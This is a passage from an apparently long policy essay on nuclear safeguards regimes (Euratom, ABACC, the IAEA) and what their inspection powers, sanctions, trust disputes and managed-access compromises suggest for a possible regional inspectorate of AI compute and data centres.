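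Under Articles 78 and 79 of the Euratom Treaty, anyone who sets up or runs a nuclear installation must declare its basic technical characteristics to the Commission, so that inspectors know where nuclear material can enter, leave and collect. The operator must also keep records that allow the Commission to account for all the material, including material in transport. The Commission must approve the technique used to chemically process spent fuel. Mildenstein points out that the IAEA has no such power to authorise what an operator does.

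A regulation fills in the detail. The Commission writes it, and the Council, which represents the member governments, approves it. The latest is the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025), in force since 6 July 2025. It runs to 131 pages and includes 15 questionnaires for different kinds of site, from power reactors to ore installations. The European Commission (2025) lists the main changes:

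- Users of small amounts of nuclear material have less to report.
- Operators of certain complex installations must plan for inspection from the design stage, and again before major changes or decommissioning.
- New templates cover types of site that will soon open, such as deep repositories for spent fuel and novel reactors.
- Operators face additional requirements to report electronically.
- The reporting rules now fit the Community's agreements with outside suppliers.

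Planning inspections early matters most where inspectors will not be able to check later. Finland is about to start burying spent fuel deep underground, where inspectors cannot recount it. Euratom and the IAEA therefore worked out their methods and equipment together while the site was still being developed. Data centres have a milder version of this problem. An owner could leave room for meters or tamper-evident cabinets fairly cheaply during construction, but adding them to a running cluster would interrupt service to paying customers.

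The regulation is less encouraging as a model because it has been updated slowly. It replaced rules from 2005. An evaluation in 2022 found that those rules had worked but were gradually losing effectiveness, mostly because the technology had changed. The Commission proposed a replacement in December 2023, which took effect about 18 months later. The next evaluation is due within ten years. Chipmakers release a new generation every year or two, so an AI inspectorate that needed its members' approval for each technical form would always be using forms designed for older hardware. It would need the power to amend the forms itself.

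### Getting through the gate

Under Article 81 of the Euratom Treaty, the Commission must consult a member state before an inspector's first assignment there, and that consultation covers all of that inspector's later visits. Once inspectors present a document of authority, they have access "at all times" to all places, data and people connected with the nuclear material, as far as the task requires. The state may send its own officials along, but they must not delay or obstruct the inspection.

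If someone refuses inspectors entry, the Commission applies to the President of the EU's Court of Justice for an order, and the President must decide within three days. If delay would be dangerous, the Commission can issue the order itself and seek the President's approval afterwards. The national authorities must then secure access. The Commission depends on them because it has no police, but a state that refused at this stage would be defying a court as well as an inspector.

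Three days would be a long time in a data centre, where an operator could stop a training run and wipe the records in minutes, leaving far less evidence than someone who had moved drums of uranium. The emergency order would help only if inspectors were already at the site. A compute inspectorate with the same legal powers would probably have to collect records continuously and keep copies out of the operator's reach.

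Most Euratom inspections are planned visits that the operator knows about. Mildenstein explains that diverting material is technically difficult at many installations, such as power reactors, so surprise adds little there. Inspectors made 82 visits unannounced or with at most 48 hours' notice in 2020, and 62 in 2021. They made some of these at the IAEA's request and together with its staff. For scale, the EU had 101 commercial power reactors in 12 countries at the end of 2024, as well as fuel plants, laboratories and stores.

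Article 82 deals with governments. Inspectors report infringements to the Commission, which can direct a member state to end one by a set date. If the state fails to comply, the Commission or another member state concerned can go straight to the Court of Justice. The founders of Euratom left out the preliminary stage, required by ordinary EU law, in which the accused government answers the complaint. Mildenstein sees this as a sign that they expected such cases to be urgent.

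### Warnings and one administration

Article 83 allows the Commission to punish a company directly. It lists four sanctions in order of severity:

1. a warning;
2. the loss of special benefits, such as financial or technical assistance;
3. up to four months under an outside administrator, whom the Commission and the member state choose together;
4. the removal of some or all of the company's nuclear material.

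The four sanctions do not include fines, which later EU laws, including the AI Act, rely on heavily. The third sanction needs the government's cooperation, since the Commission and the government must agree on the administrator. An appeal suspends any of the sanctions unless the Court orders otherwise.

The Commission has seldom used this power. Mildenstein counts eight decisions between 1990 and 2006, and a ninth followed in 2021. Eight of the nine were warnings, and four concerned British sites. The only heavier penalty came in the first case, against Advanced Nuclear Fuels (ANF), which made reactor fuel at Lingen in West Germany.

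The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 1 August 1990* (1990) describes how workers at Lingen mistakenly shipped uranium to the United States. On 8 May 1990, workers moved a pallet holding four boxes of uranium to take one box out. Someone then left the pallet outside, beside a storage area for empty containers, and forgot it. Three days later, another employee was preparing 72 empty containers for return to the parent company in the United States. He saw the radioactivity labels on the pallet, assumed they were out of date because of where the pallet stood, and replaced them with labels marked "empty". A lorry took the uranium to Luxembourg airport that evening, and it was flown to Seattle the next day. It reached the parent company's plant at Richland, Washington, on 15 May, where a routine radiation check revealed that the containers were full.

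The three boxes held about 147 kg of low-enriched uranium, including at most 5 kg of uranium-235, or about a fifteenth of the IAEA's significant quantity for uranium of this kind. Nobody had opened the boxes. ANF told the Commission within a day, and the Commission accepted that there had been no intent. It still ruled out a mere warning, because the company had exported nuclear material without giving notice or recording the export in its books, and had no second check that could have caught the mistake. The general rule required advance notice only for shipments above one "effective kilogram", a unit calculated by multiplying the weight of enriched uranium by the square of its enrichment. The boxes held less than 0.2 effective kilograms, but special terms that the Commission had set for the Lingen plant in 1985 required notice of smaller exports too.

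The administrators could deal only with safeguards, which meant correcting the company's internal rules and watching staff apply them, but for that purpose they could see any document and give any instruction to managers or staff. Their term ran from 21 August to 21 December. ANF appealed on 6 October, arguing, among other things, that the Commission could have sent inspectors instead. In *Advanced Nuclear Fuels GmbH v Commission of the European Communities* (1990), the European Court of Justice ordered on 7 December that the sanction be enforced for the remaining two weeks of the term. By then the company had said that it did not object to the administrators staying. A company that did object could have used an appeal to keep them out for much of the four months.

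The Court also observed that ANF had learned of the loss from someone else. Euratom's inspectors had not found it either. Without the radiation check at Richland, the first chance to notice the loss would probably have been the company's annual stocktaking in early July. The case is good evidence that the Commission will act against a company in a large member state over a bookkeeping failure, but weak evidence that its inspectors detect such failures. It may even have given operators a reason not to report accidents, since ANF reported its own and received the harshest penalty the Commission has ever imposed. ANF could hardly have kept quiet, because its American parent already knew, but another operator might have been able to.

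The most recent case, the European Commission's *Commission Decision (Euratom) 2021/1802* (2021), concerns a nuclear research campus belonging to the Instituto Superior Técnico in Portugal. The campus had not given the Commission a correct and complete technical description of its site on time, and it had not set up an accounting system that could report everything it held. The Commission issued a warning and gave the campus three months to explain how it had fixed these problems.

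The Portuguese failure appears more basic than ANF's, because ANF made one mistake in a working ledger, whereas the Portuguese centre could not produce a reliable inventory. The published summary of the decision gives no quantities, but a research campus usually holds far less nuclear material than a fuel factory and does not routinely ship uranium abroad. If that explains the lighter sanction, the Commission considered how much harm a failure could do as well as how bad the records were. A compute inspectorate would find similar sites at universities, which may own a few hundred chips and employ nobody to keep an inventory of them.

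### Fuel supply as leverage

The sanction at the top of the list, removal of nuclear material, rests on an unusual ownership arrangement. Under Article 86 of the treaty, the Community owns the enriched uranium and plutonium that companies produce or import for civil use. Article 87 gives the companies possession and an unlimited right to use these materials. Mildenstein calls the Community's ownership nominal, and it changes little in daily business, but it means that if the Commission withdrew fuel from a company, it would be taking back something the Community already owned.

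A separate body, the Euratom Supply Agency, handles trade. *BREXATOM* (Sudakovova, 2019) explains that the agency can conclude supply contracts for nuclear material and has an option to buy what the member states produce. The agency describes its mission as keeping supply regular and equitable for all users. Although enforcement is not its purpose, control of supply helps an inspectorate in several ways.

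Supply contracts give inspectors a second record of who should have what, which they can compare with the operator's ledger. When ANF discovered its mistake, it had to inform the Supply Agency as well as the safeguards directorate. An inspectorate that sees purchases can ask why a delivery never appeared in the books, which is much easier to answer than whether a company is hiding something.

The Commission can also threaten to withdraw a company's nuclear material, but this is a blunt sanction because a power station without fuel eventually shuts down, which harms everyone who depends on its electricity. None of the nine sanction decisions withdrew material. The threat would be believable over a deliberate diversion, but hardly over a late form.

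The strongest incentive for strict inspection may come from outside the EU. Euratom has nuclear cooperation agreements with nine countries, including the United States, Canada, Australia and Kazakhstan. These agreements set conditions on how buyers use the material, and Article 77 requires the Commission to check that the conditions are met. If a supplier lost faith in those checks, every utility in the Community could have trouble buying fuel. A Belgian power company therefore has a commercial reason to want strict inspection of a German one, even if it isn't concerned about nuclear weapons, and within a friendly bloc this may be a better motive than fear.

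No published proposal appears to apply this to AI, but an equivalent agency would buy or license advanced chips for all its members and deliver them on condition of inspection. The parallel is imperfect because reactors need new fuel every year or two, while chips work for years after delivery. A company whose supply was cut off could keep running its existing cluster. The cutoff would mainly hurt companies that need the next generation of chips to keep up, which includes nearly all frontier AI companies.

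### Two hundred tonnes lost at sea

Supply records are useful only if they describe real trade. In November 1968, the freighter *Scheersberg A* left Antwerp with about 200 tonnes of uranium concentrate, the powder that mills produce from ore. The drums were labelled "Plumbat", which suggested a lead compound. A West German chemical firm, Asmara Chemie, had bought the concentrate in Belgium and arranged for a Milan paint company to process it. The ship was bound for Genoa but never arrived. Some weeks later it docked in Turkey with an empty hold.

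Journalists who reconstructed the voyage in the 1970s concluded that Israeli agents had set up the purchase and moved the drums to another ship in the eastern Mediterranean. Israel has never confirmed this. The IAEA counts 10 tonnes of natural uranium as one significant quantity, so the cargo amounted to nearly 20 significant quantities. It could have fuelled a plutonium-producing reactor, such as Israel's at Dimona, for years.

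Euratom had known about the sale and allowed it. On paper, the uranium was moving between member states, so the sale did not get the scrutiny an export would have. The seller was genuine, and the documents were consistent because the people behind the scheme had supplied most of them. Officials seem not to have asked why a paint company would process 200 tonnes of uranium, and no one followed the ship. The loss came to light months later, when the uranium failed to arrive in Italy, too late for an inspection.

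The Commission could do little about the missing uranium. Its inspectors were accountants and engineers with no authority on the high seas or in Turkey. Community ownership did not help, because it covers enriched uranium and plutonium but not natural uranium. The inspectors had to leave the investigation to national governments, which did not recover the uranium. The public learned of the loss only in 1977, when Paul Leventhal, a former US Senate aide, described it at a conference.

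The Plumbat theft and the accidental Lingen loss both happened in transit, after the sender's responsibility had ended in practice and before a recipient had signed for anything. By 1990, Euratom's rules required advance notice of exports and signed receipts from carriers, but these did not prevent the Lingen loss because nobody knew there was anything to declare. Advanced chips are much easier to move than drums of uranium. A false buyer in one member state could order them legally and pass them on to a country outside the bloc. An inspectorate would have to confirm that the chips had been installed where the buyer said, since a customs form would only record what the buyer claimed.

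### What Britain had to rebuild

Britain came under Euratom safeguards when it joined the European Communities in 1973 and left them at the end of 2020. As a nuclear-weapon state, it had no legal duty to keep accepting most of these inspections. It rebuilt the system anyway because it had promised an equally effective regime in its exit agreement and foreign suppliers would not trade without one.

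Two years before Britain's departure from Euratom took effect, Sudakovova listed what the country would need. Parliament had to pass a new safeguards law. The national nuclear regulator had to recruit and train inspectors and build a computer system to track material, which would run in parallel with Euratom's before replacing it. The government had to negotiate a new agreement with the IAEA and new cooperation agreements with supplier countries. It also had to take over Euratom's equipment at British sites and reimburse the EU for it. EDF Energy, which ran Britain's nuclear power stations, saw no particular benefit in leaving. A parliamentary committee hoped for more flexibility, such as no longer having to submit investments in new plants for review.

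The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Safeguards Annual Report 2025* describes Britain's safeguards since it left Euratom. The regulator oversees 67 areas with their own material accounts, plus more than 130 small holders such as universities and small businesses. It sent the IAEA over a thousand reports that year, with about half a million lines of data. Britain now has its own cooperation agreements with the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan and Euratom. So a wealthy state with an experienced regulator can leave a pooled inspectorate without its nuclear trade collapsing. However, records at British sites still do not quite match what the IAEA receives, because domestic rules and the IAEA agreement require different formats.

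British officials now inspect British companies, whereas before 2021 the inspectors worked for Euratom, which Britain did not control. The Office for Nuclear Regulation made 20 on-site inspections in 2025, down from the 32 reported in its *Safeguards Annual Report 2023*. Two of the 20 found gaps that the operators had to correct, so the regulator does not automatically approve what it inspects. But the IAEA's 31 inspections in 2025 covered only four facilities on two sites, and a foreign government that wants assurance about the remaining sites has to rely on Britain's own inspections.

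The difficulty of replacing a pooled inspectorate also helps keep members in it. A government that resents one inspection will hesitate to leave if it would have to replace the computers, staff and trade agreements that membership provides. A new AI inspectorate would lack this advantage. In its first years, a member could leave and lose very little, unless membership already brought something valuable, such as easier access to chips.

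### The bargain of 1957

Euratom's founders accepted these powers mainly to satisfy the United States, according to Mildenstein, who draws on the legal scholar Anna Södersten. The United States was then the world's largest supplier of nuclear material, and it insisted that buyers use its exports only for civilian purposes and keep them traceable. The founders also feared one another, and a common inspectorate reassured West Germany's neighbours that the country would not build a bomb. They also wanted to share the cost of an expensive new industry.

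Euratom's inspections were also easier to accept because civil nuclear power barely existed in 1957. Few companies had much to lose from inspection, and those that came later built their plants under the rules. France could accept the system because it did not cover French weapons work. Like ABACC, Euratom's system owed a good deal to the United States, in this case to US terms of sale, although both look purely regional.

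Governments have continued to accept this arrangement. Every country that joined the EU accepted Euratom safeguards as part of membership. The Council approved the new regulation in February 2025, and the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision approving a Commission Regulation (Euratom)* (2023) describes safeguards as the Community's exclusive competence without explaining why. But these states were either renewing a power they had granted long ago or accepting it as a small part of EU membership. Governments that considered the question separately tended to decide differently. Argentina and Brazil chose to keep their national authorities. Britain's 2016 referendum question did not mention Euratom, but the government decided to leave it as well as the EU. Silke Goldberg, a lawyer whom Sudakovova quotes, thought this reflected reluctance to accept the jurisdiction of a non-British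 institution.

For AI, the conditions of 1957 hold only in part. An American supplier is again dominant, this time in chips, and the cost of keeping up again gives smaller states a reason to pool resources. But the companies are already large, and no court has authority over Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea together. These governments would be unlikely to let a foreign body's officials enter any data centre on request and sanction its owner. They might accept a narrower arrangement, in which a company that buys chips through a joint agency agrees to inspection in the purchase contract. The inspectors' right of entry would then come from that contract, which a national court could enforce like any other.

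## Why outsiders accept, or doubt, a regional agency's findings

A clause in a purchase contract could get inspectors into a data centre, but it would not make a suspicious foreign government believe their report, and the second premise depends on that belief. Euratom faced this problem first, and the Soviet Union argued against Euratom.

### The quarrel over self-inspection

When governments began negotiating the NPT in the mid-1960s, Euratom had already been inspecting for several years. The United States was content to rely on it, and since 1958 had let Euratom check the nuclear material that Americans sold to Western Europe, although it kept the right to send its own inspectors to most other customers. Soviet negotiators called the arrangement self-inspection. All six Euratom members belonged to NATO, and West Germany, the member the Soviet Union feared most, helped pay for the inspectorate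 and supplied some of its staff. Belgium and Italy might be reassured if their own officials certified that West Germany was not building a bomb, but the Soviet Union would have to take those officials' word for it.

The objection holds even if nobody lies. Allies might share a blind spot, go easy on a partner during an unrelated crisis, or privately decide that a partner's bomb would benefit them. Outsiders cannot tell an honest report from a dishonest one.

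Euratom's members also had reasonable arguments against IAEA inspections. Their companies already admitted Euratom inspectors, who had stronger legal powers than the IAEA's. A second set of inspectors would cost more and might pass industrial secrets to competitors or the Eastern bloc. France, as a nuclear-weapon state, would be exempt from the new inspections, so the common market would no longer treat every company alike, as it was supposed to. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty with the safeguards article left blank because they could not agree on it. They added the article the following January.

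The fourth paragraph of Article III lets states conclude their safeguards agreements with the IAEA "either individually or together with other States". According to Mildenstein, writing for the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, Euratom's members had asked for the option of acting as a group so that they could keep their own system. The Soviet Union got IAEA inspectors into West Germany, and Euratom kept its own inspections. The negotiators left for later the question of what IAEA inspectors would do at plants that Euratom already inspected, and Euratom's members without nuclear weapons held back from ratifying the treaty until that was settled.

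### Due account, separate conclusion

The IAEA signed an agreement with Euratom and seven of Euratom's member states in April 1973. Its central rule is that the IAEA must take "due account" of how effective Euratom's system is, but must still include independent measurements and observations in its own verification. For example, if the IAEA would normally weigh 100 of a plant's 1,000 uranium containers, it might weigh only 30 when it has good reason to trust Euratom's weighing. It could not skip the weighing entirely and rely on Euratom's figures.

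The IAEA's standard agreement already required it to take account of a country's national system, so the similar rule for Euratom did not by itself give Euratom special status. The special terms were in a protocol attached to the agreement. Euratom collects the operators' reports, keeps the central accounts and reports changes in stock to the IAEA every month. It draws up the general inspection schedule in cooperation with the IAEA, and the two agencies' inspectors visit at the same time. IAEA inspectors may just observe Euratom's inspectors where that is enough to meet the IAEA's aims. Mildenstein concludes that the protocol leaves general control of routine inspections with Euratom and gives the IAEA a right to be present and observe. Japan, which belonged to no regional agency, waited until 1976 to ratify the NPT and then obtained comparable terms for its national inspectorate. Apparently,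 any competent inspectorate could earn this treatment, even one run by a single state.

The IAEA's independence under the agreement is weak in some respects. It needs the consent of Euratom and the states for the inspectors it assigns. It may ask for a special inspection, with wider access than usual, but it has rarely done so because member states strongly resisted. Only an arbitration panel can settle disputes between the IAEA and Euratom, and nobody has ever convened one. However, if the IAEA finds that it cannot verify that material has stayed in peaceful use, its board can report the matter to the UN Security Council, and Euratom cannot prevent this by vouching for its members.

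### Three ways of sharing the work

At first, IAEA inspectors observed Euratom's inspections at plants with natural, depleted or low-enriched uranium, with one IAEA inspector for each Euratom inspector. At enrichment plants and at sites with plutonium or highly enriched uranium, where a mistake would matter more, the two agencies formed joint teams.

Both arrangements required a lot of inspection effort. *Safeguards in the European Union*, a 1995 paper by Thorstensen and Chitumbo of the IAEA's safeguards department, gives the figures. The IAEA was spending 450 inspector-days a year at a single uranium fuel plant, mostly observing other inspectors. Two plants making mixed uranium-plutonium fuel took about 650 and 400. In 1990 the IAEA collected more than 300 samples for analysis and Euratom probably collected at least as many, though about half the total would have been enough. Each body was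 also developing its own video surveillance system. A joint review in 1991 found that the IAEA was inspecting far more heavily inside the Community than outside it. States that already had a second inspectorate were therefore taking up more of the IAEA's effort, although "due account" was meant to reduce it.

In April 1992 Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, and the European commissioner for energy signed the New Partnership Approach, which replaced both arrangements. Its main principle is "one job, one person". If a task needs one inspector, one inspector from either body does it, and quality checks allow the other to rely on the result. The two bodies also agreed to share laboratories, buy common equipment and train inspectors together.

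Sharing tasks revived the old objection that the IAEA would be taking allies' word if it let Euratom do its work. Blix told the IAEA's board in June 1992 that its members would probably accept a genuine partnership but would not accept delegation. His test was whether the IAEA had all the information it needed and reached its own conclusion.

At ordinary power reactors, for example, the IAEA relies on Euratom's inspectors for some of the work but has a way to check what they did. Inspectors do one full stocktaking a year and three shorter visits, which a single inspector from either body can make. Euratom's inspector may install or remove the surveillance cameras. These are sealed units designed to reveal tampering, with a device that records where they were installed and removed. Staff from both bodies then review the pictures together in Luxembourg.

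The IAEA's effort in these states fell from about 3,000 inspector-days a year in 1990–91 to about 1,200. Thorstensen and Chitumbo acknowledge that the closure of two large facilities accounts for part of this, so the 60 percent fall overstates what partnership achieved. Some of their figures for individual plants are better evidence of its effect. Effort fell from 450 days to 65 at one German uranium fuel plant, and from about 410 to 290 by 1993 at a mixed-fuel plant, where more savings were expected. The IAEA used some of the saved time to inspect the newly independent states of the former Soviet Union.

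Euratom made 1,167 on-site inspections in 2016. At about that time, it conducted around 60 percent of its inspections jointly with the IAEA, which would be roughly 700 a year. Many of the rest were presumably in France and Britain, where the IAEA inspects only selected civil sites.

The IAEA can find things that Euratom does not, even though the two work jointly. Under the Additional Protocol, in force for the EU's non-nuclear-weapon states since 2004, the IAEA can visit places that hold no declared material. On one such visit, its inspectors found nuclear material that was missing from the accounts. The operator had recorded it as used up, discarded or transferred to waste, but it was still on the site, badly stored. The IAEA passed the information on, which, according to Mildenstein, led to the Commission's 2021 warning to the Portuguese research campus. Euratom had the power to punish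 the operator, but the IAEA found the problem. One case at a small site cannot show how often this happens, but it is an argument for the outside check that Euratom's own lawyers accept.

### How the IAEA came to accept ABACC

Euratom inspected alone for well over a decade before it had to share the work, but ABACC had no such period. In December 1991, Argentina, Brazil, ABACC and the IAEA signed the Quadripartite Agreement, which put all nuclear material in both countries under IAEA safeguards as well as ABACC's. Marco Marzo, cited by Bandarra, recalled that ABACC's first secretary signed the agreement one day after the agency came into existence.

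The agreement gave Argentina and Brazil the same basic obligations toward the IAEA that NPT members have, without requiring them to join the treaty. Argentina joined anyway in 1995, and Brazil in 1998. As with Euratom, the IAEA coordinates its work with ABACC but must be able to reach its own conclusion.

Marzo also recalled that IAEA inspectors at first doubted whether ABACC could carry out technical verification. They doubted its competence more than its honesty. As a new agency with borrowed staff and no laboratory of its own, ABACC had little to show them, and by his account it took three years to convince them. It did so partly by writing detailed procedures for each type of inspection and bringing in specialists from Euratom, the IAEA and American laboratories such as Los Alamos and Oak Ridge to help with training and measurement. Enrichment plants took longer, because inspectors had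 to rule out undeclared production without learning how the machines worked.

ABACC won acceptance by inspecting alongside people who doubted it and could compare its results with their own. A compute inspectorate would have to earn the same kind of reputation without other inspectors working alongside it to check its results.

### "Pending this"

The Additional Protocol, which is designed to detect undeclared activity, requires much more than the Quadripartite Agreement. A state that signs it has to describe research on the fuel cycle even where no nuclear material is involved, map every building on a nuclear site, and submit ten-year plans. Inspectors may take environmental samples at places the IAEA chooses, sometimes with less than two hours' notice.

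Argentina and Brazil have resisted the IAEA's Additional Protocol for several reasons. Kassenova (2016), in *Brazil, Argentina, and the Politics of Global Nonproliferation and Nuclear Safeguards*, reports that South American governments often ask why they should accept more duties while the nuclear-weapon states keep their weapons. She doubts that this is the main motive for Argentina and Brazil, and thinks they worry more that rich countries will use non-proliferation as a reason to deny them technology, as the United States did in the 1970s and 1980s. Brazil is also developing a nuclear-powered submarine and does not want inspectors to move freely through the workshops.

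ABACC's defenders also object to the protocol because, they say, a search for hidden activity starts from distrust, while their system starts from a declaration that each side is prepared to believe and then checks. They also fear that the protocol would make ABACC irrelevant. When Argentina's government reopened the question in 2016, Grupo Convergencia, a group of Argentine academics and security specialists, warned that if Argentina signed without Brazil, it would end the system the two countries had built. Euratom's experience gives some support to the fear of irrelevance. Mildenstein describes its role in the search for undeclared activity as little more than that of an information broker between the member states and the IAEA.

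The dispute reached a critical point in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, where exporting countries set common rules for nuclear trade. Until 2011 the group asked members only for restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. It then moved to limit those sales to countries with an Additional Protocol. Argentina and Brazil, both members of the group, insisted that it recognise ABACC. The final text accepts a country that has an Additional Protocol or, "pending this", applies IAEA safeguards that include a regional system of accounting and control.

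Brazil's foreign ministry announced that the group now treated ABACC's safeguards as an alternative to the protocol. Others read the same words as a temporary exception. According to Kassenova, three specialists who knew the negotiations well took "pending this" to express hope that both countries would eventually sign the protocol, or at least adopt its most important elements. The group's chairman at the time, Piet de Klerk, called the protocol the norm for such exports. The wording favours the chairman's reading, since "pending" implies that the arrangement is temporary. But it sets no deadline, so the exception can last as long as the two countries want.

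It has lasted fifteen years so far. ABACC hosted the 24th meeting of the committee that oversees the Quadripartite Agreement on 3 November 2026, with the IAEA and both governments present, and neither government appears to have announced that it will sign the protocol. Argentina has the stronger commercial reason to sign. Kassenova argued in 2016 that its export-oriented nuclear industry would benefit from the extra confidence, and at the IAEA's General Conference in September 2026, Argentina presented a strategy for selling nuclear technology abroad (Caldero, 2026, *Argentina Takes Its Nuclear Export Plan to Vienna*). But signing without Brazil would strain the partnership ABACC depends on.

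Outside pressure may also be easing. Petronotícias' *AGÊNCIA ATÔMICA APROVA ACORDO NUCLEAR ENTRE ESTADOS UNIDOS E ARÁBIA SAUDITA* reports that in November 2026 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, called the inspection terms in a planned agreement between the United States and Saudi Arabia "very satisfactory", although they omit the protocol. Those terms allow visits at two hours' notice, but only to nuclear facilities. If Washington no longer insists that Saudi Arabia accept the protocol, it will have a harder time insisting that Brazil accept it.

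### Supplement or shield

A regional agency can add to global inspection or give its members a respectable reason to refuse some of it. There is good evidence that ABACC does both.

When Alfonsín's government proposed bilateral nuclear controls to Brazil in 1985, it wanted a system independent of the IAEA that the IAEA would still find credible. Bandarra shows that the aim was to assure other countries of peaceful intentions well enough that joining the NPT would be unnecessary. Rubens Barbosa, a Brazilian ambassador, observed at the time, without meaning it as a criticism, that regional self-management would give Argentina's programme greater legitimacy and protect it from suspicion.

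Before 1991, the IAEA could inspect only particular plants and materials in Argentina and Brazil, mostly those covered by foreign suppliers' conditions. Afterwards it could inspect all the nuclear material in both countries. The two governments had refused this for two decades but accepted it when it came with an agency of their own. This suggests that ABACC did more to increase outside inspection than to limit it, at least at first.

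ABACC's role seems to differ by task. For declared material, it supplements the IAEA, which measures the same containers and would notice if the regional figures were wrong. For undeclared activity, it has served more to shield Argentina and Brazil from further inspection, since both governments cite it when they decline the Additional Protocol, even though ABACC does not do the protocol's job. Kassenova suggests giving ABACC authority to look for undeclared material itself. Outsiders would still want someone else to check that search, for the reason Moscow gave in the 1960s.

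Euratom's members also began by defending their own system against the IAEA, but they eventually accepted the Additional Protocol, even though it reduced Euratom's role. A bloc that wants outsiders to trust it could likewise let its regional agency lose some importance, since willingness to do so is fairly persuasive evidence that the agency isn't there to hide anything.

### Who would check the checkers of AI?

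In both nuclear cases, wary outsiders accepted the regional system once a body with a different membership could take its own measurements. The United States trusted Euratom's inspections alone after 1958, but it was a friend and a supplier. The record contains no example of a rival accepting a regional agency's findings alone. AI has no global inspectorate, so a middle-power agency would start in the position Euratom was in during the 1960s. China could raise almost the same objection to inspections by Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea that the Soviet Union raised to Euratom's. Several partial substitutes for the IAEA are imaginable, though applying the nuclear comparison to compute is an inference.

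One is a second bloc. A European agency and a Pacific one could each re-inspect some of the other's sites, and neither would have to repeat everything. If outsiders choose a share *f* of inspections at random and repeat them, and the regional agency has falsified *k* reports, the chance of catching at least one is roughly

1 − (1 − f)^k

If one inspection in ten is repeated, the chance of catching at least one false report is 10 percent when there is only one, about 52 percent when there are seven, and about 90 percent when there are 22. Repeat inspections would therefore probably expose an agency that often files false reports, but would probably miss a single data centre that the agency was protecting. They also work only if the evidence is still there when the second team arrives and the team recognises it. The larger weakness is political, because two blocs of American allies would convince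 each other but perhaps nobody else. A bloc that included India, Brazil or Indonesia would be more persuasive to Beijing, but it would need engineers who could judge a large cluster, and the cluster's owners would be less willing to let them in.

It would be easier, at least on paper, for the bloc to invite officials from states outside it, including both the United States and China, to accompany its inspectors as observers. But Euratom's early experience is discouraging. The IAEA had to match Euratom inspector for inspector, which was costly even though the IAEA's staff were professionals with a right to take measurements. Invited observers without that right would see only what the hosts showed them. An observer watching an inspector read out a serial number could confirm that the inspector read it correctly, but not that the chip matches its label. The host could also withdraw an invitation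 during a dispute, when other countries would most need an observer's report.

If the agency published its methods, any outsider could calculate whether its procedures can find a missing cluster of a given size. The agency could also release its error margins and the numbers of surprise visits and unresolved discrepancies. Independent engineers could test the same instruments on their own machines. But publishing a sound method doesn't prove that inspectors followed it at a particular site, and a detailed account of where they look would also help a cheat work out where they don't. Publication can answer the charge of incompetence, which ABACC faced in its first years, but it can do little about the charge of collusion.

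Chip suppliers might be a more influential audience than any of these, because they can withhold chips. The 2011 rule on nuclear exports gave ABACC's safeguards a commercial value, and a similar rule could make the bloc's inspections a condition for buying advanced chips. Suppliers would then have a reason to examine the agency's work closely. But several of the key supplier countries would probably be members of the bloc, and the most powerful supplier outside it is the United States. If Washington's approval decided whether the findings counted, the bloc would no longer rely on American intelligence but would still depend on the United States to accept its findings.

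Unlike the IAEA's board, none of the four could take an unsatisfactory answer to the Security Council. Combining them could still be worthwhile, since a second bloc could learn from published methods what it should be able to reproduce. The first bloc could also prepare for a future outside inspector by keeping sealed duplicates of its inspection records under the joint control of several members. Its founding agreement could allow a later international body to open them and repeat the measurements. Argentina and Brazil accepted their outside inspector at the start, when neither had years of private findings to defend. Members of an AI agency might be much less willing to do so once the agency was well established.

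## What inspectors are not allowed to see

Even inspectors whom outsiders trust have to work around things their hosts will not show them. Companies hide designs from competitors, and governments hide military work. The third premise is that inspections can provide meaningful verification without exposing either kind of secret. Brazil has tested this premise twice, at a uranium enrichment plant and in its plans for a nuclear-powered submarine.

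The usual compromise is managed access, which lets inspectors confirm a fact without seeing the secrets around it. Hosts might cover a machine or switch off screens, or inspectors might pick a few rooms at random and skip the rest. The Additional Protocol allows this to protect commercial secrets, information that would help someone build a bomb, and the safety and security of a site. But the arrangements must still let the IAEA give credible assurance that nothing undeclared is there.

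That condition separates managed access from refusal. If inspectors cannot answer their question, the host has in effect refused access, even if it let them into the building. The United States' Additional Protocol has both a managed-access provision and a national security exclusion, which lets the government keep inspectors away from a place entirely. In *Brazil as Litmus Test*, Squassoni and Fite report Brazilian comments that any protocol Brazil signed would also contain both, and they thought this might further erode confidence in Brazil.

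### The covered centrifuges at Resende

In 2000 Brazil's state nuclear fuel company hired the navy to build a commercial enrichment plant at Resende. The plant uses centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to separate out the lighter isotope, uranium-235. Each centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so engineers connect many in a chain called a cascade. The navy's design had two magnetic bearings instead of the usual one, and Brazil claimed it was up to 30 percent more efficient than earlier equipment.

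When IAEA inspectors visited in early 2004, they found parts of the plant covered. Brazilian officials told them they could test the area around the plant and the uranium going in and out, but that letting them see the machines would allow competitors to steal the design. According to Squassoni and Fite, Brazil reportedly feared that it would have only two hours to cover the sensitive parts before an inspection. The IAEA already inspected ten other centrifuge facilities (Carnegie Endowment 2004), so concessions to Brazil could have affected what other countries asked for.

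Brazil's foreign ministry said the plant would enrich uranium to only 5 percent, according to the Brazilian public broadcaster EBC (2004). To check this, the IAEA had to confirm that all the declared uranium came out again, that none of it was enriched beyond the declared level, and that nobody was running undeclared uranium through the machines between visits.

Measuring what enters and leaves a plant is a good way to check for missing uranium. Iran Watch's *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle* argues that it would not be enough at Resende, because a large plant could have a considerable amount of material unaccounted for. The IAEA's expected error of 0.2 percent suggests a smaller problem. For a plant that took in 200 tonnes of natural uranium a year, the error would be 400 kg, containing about 3 kg of uranium-235, far below a significant quantity. Undeclared uranium is harder to detect, because someone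 could bring in a cylinder, enrich the contents and take them away, and the declared figures would still balance. Inspectors therefore want to see the pipework, which largely determines how far a cascade enriches and where someone could draw gas off.

On 19 October 2004, three inspectors returned under restrictions that the IAEA had accepted the day before. Dawn's *UN experts inspect Brazilian N-plant* (2004) says they came partly to find out whether the restrictions would impede their work. According to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005), they reportedly saw the centrifuges' pipes and valves but not the other components. Under the apparent compromise, Brazil could keep the bearings covered in the plant's first module of four cascades but had to redesign the casings for later modules. The IAEA's plan added seals and surveillance where gas enters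 and leaves the cascades.

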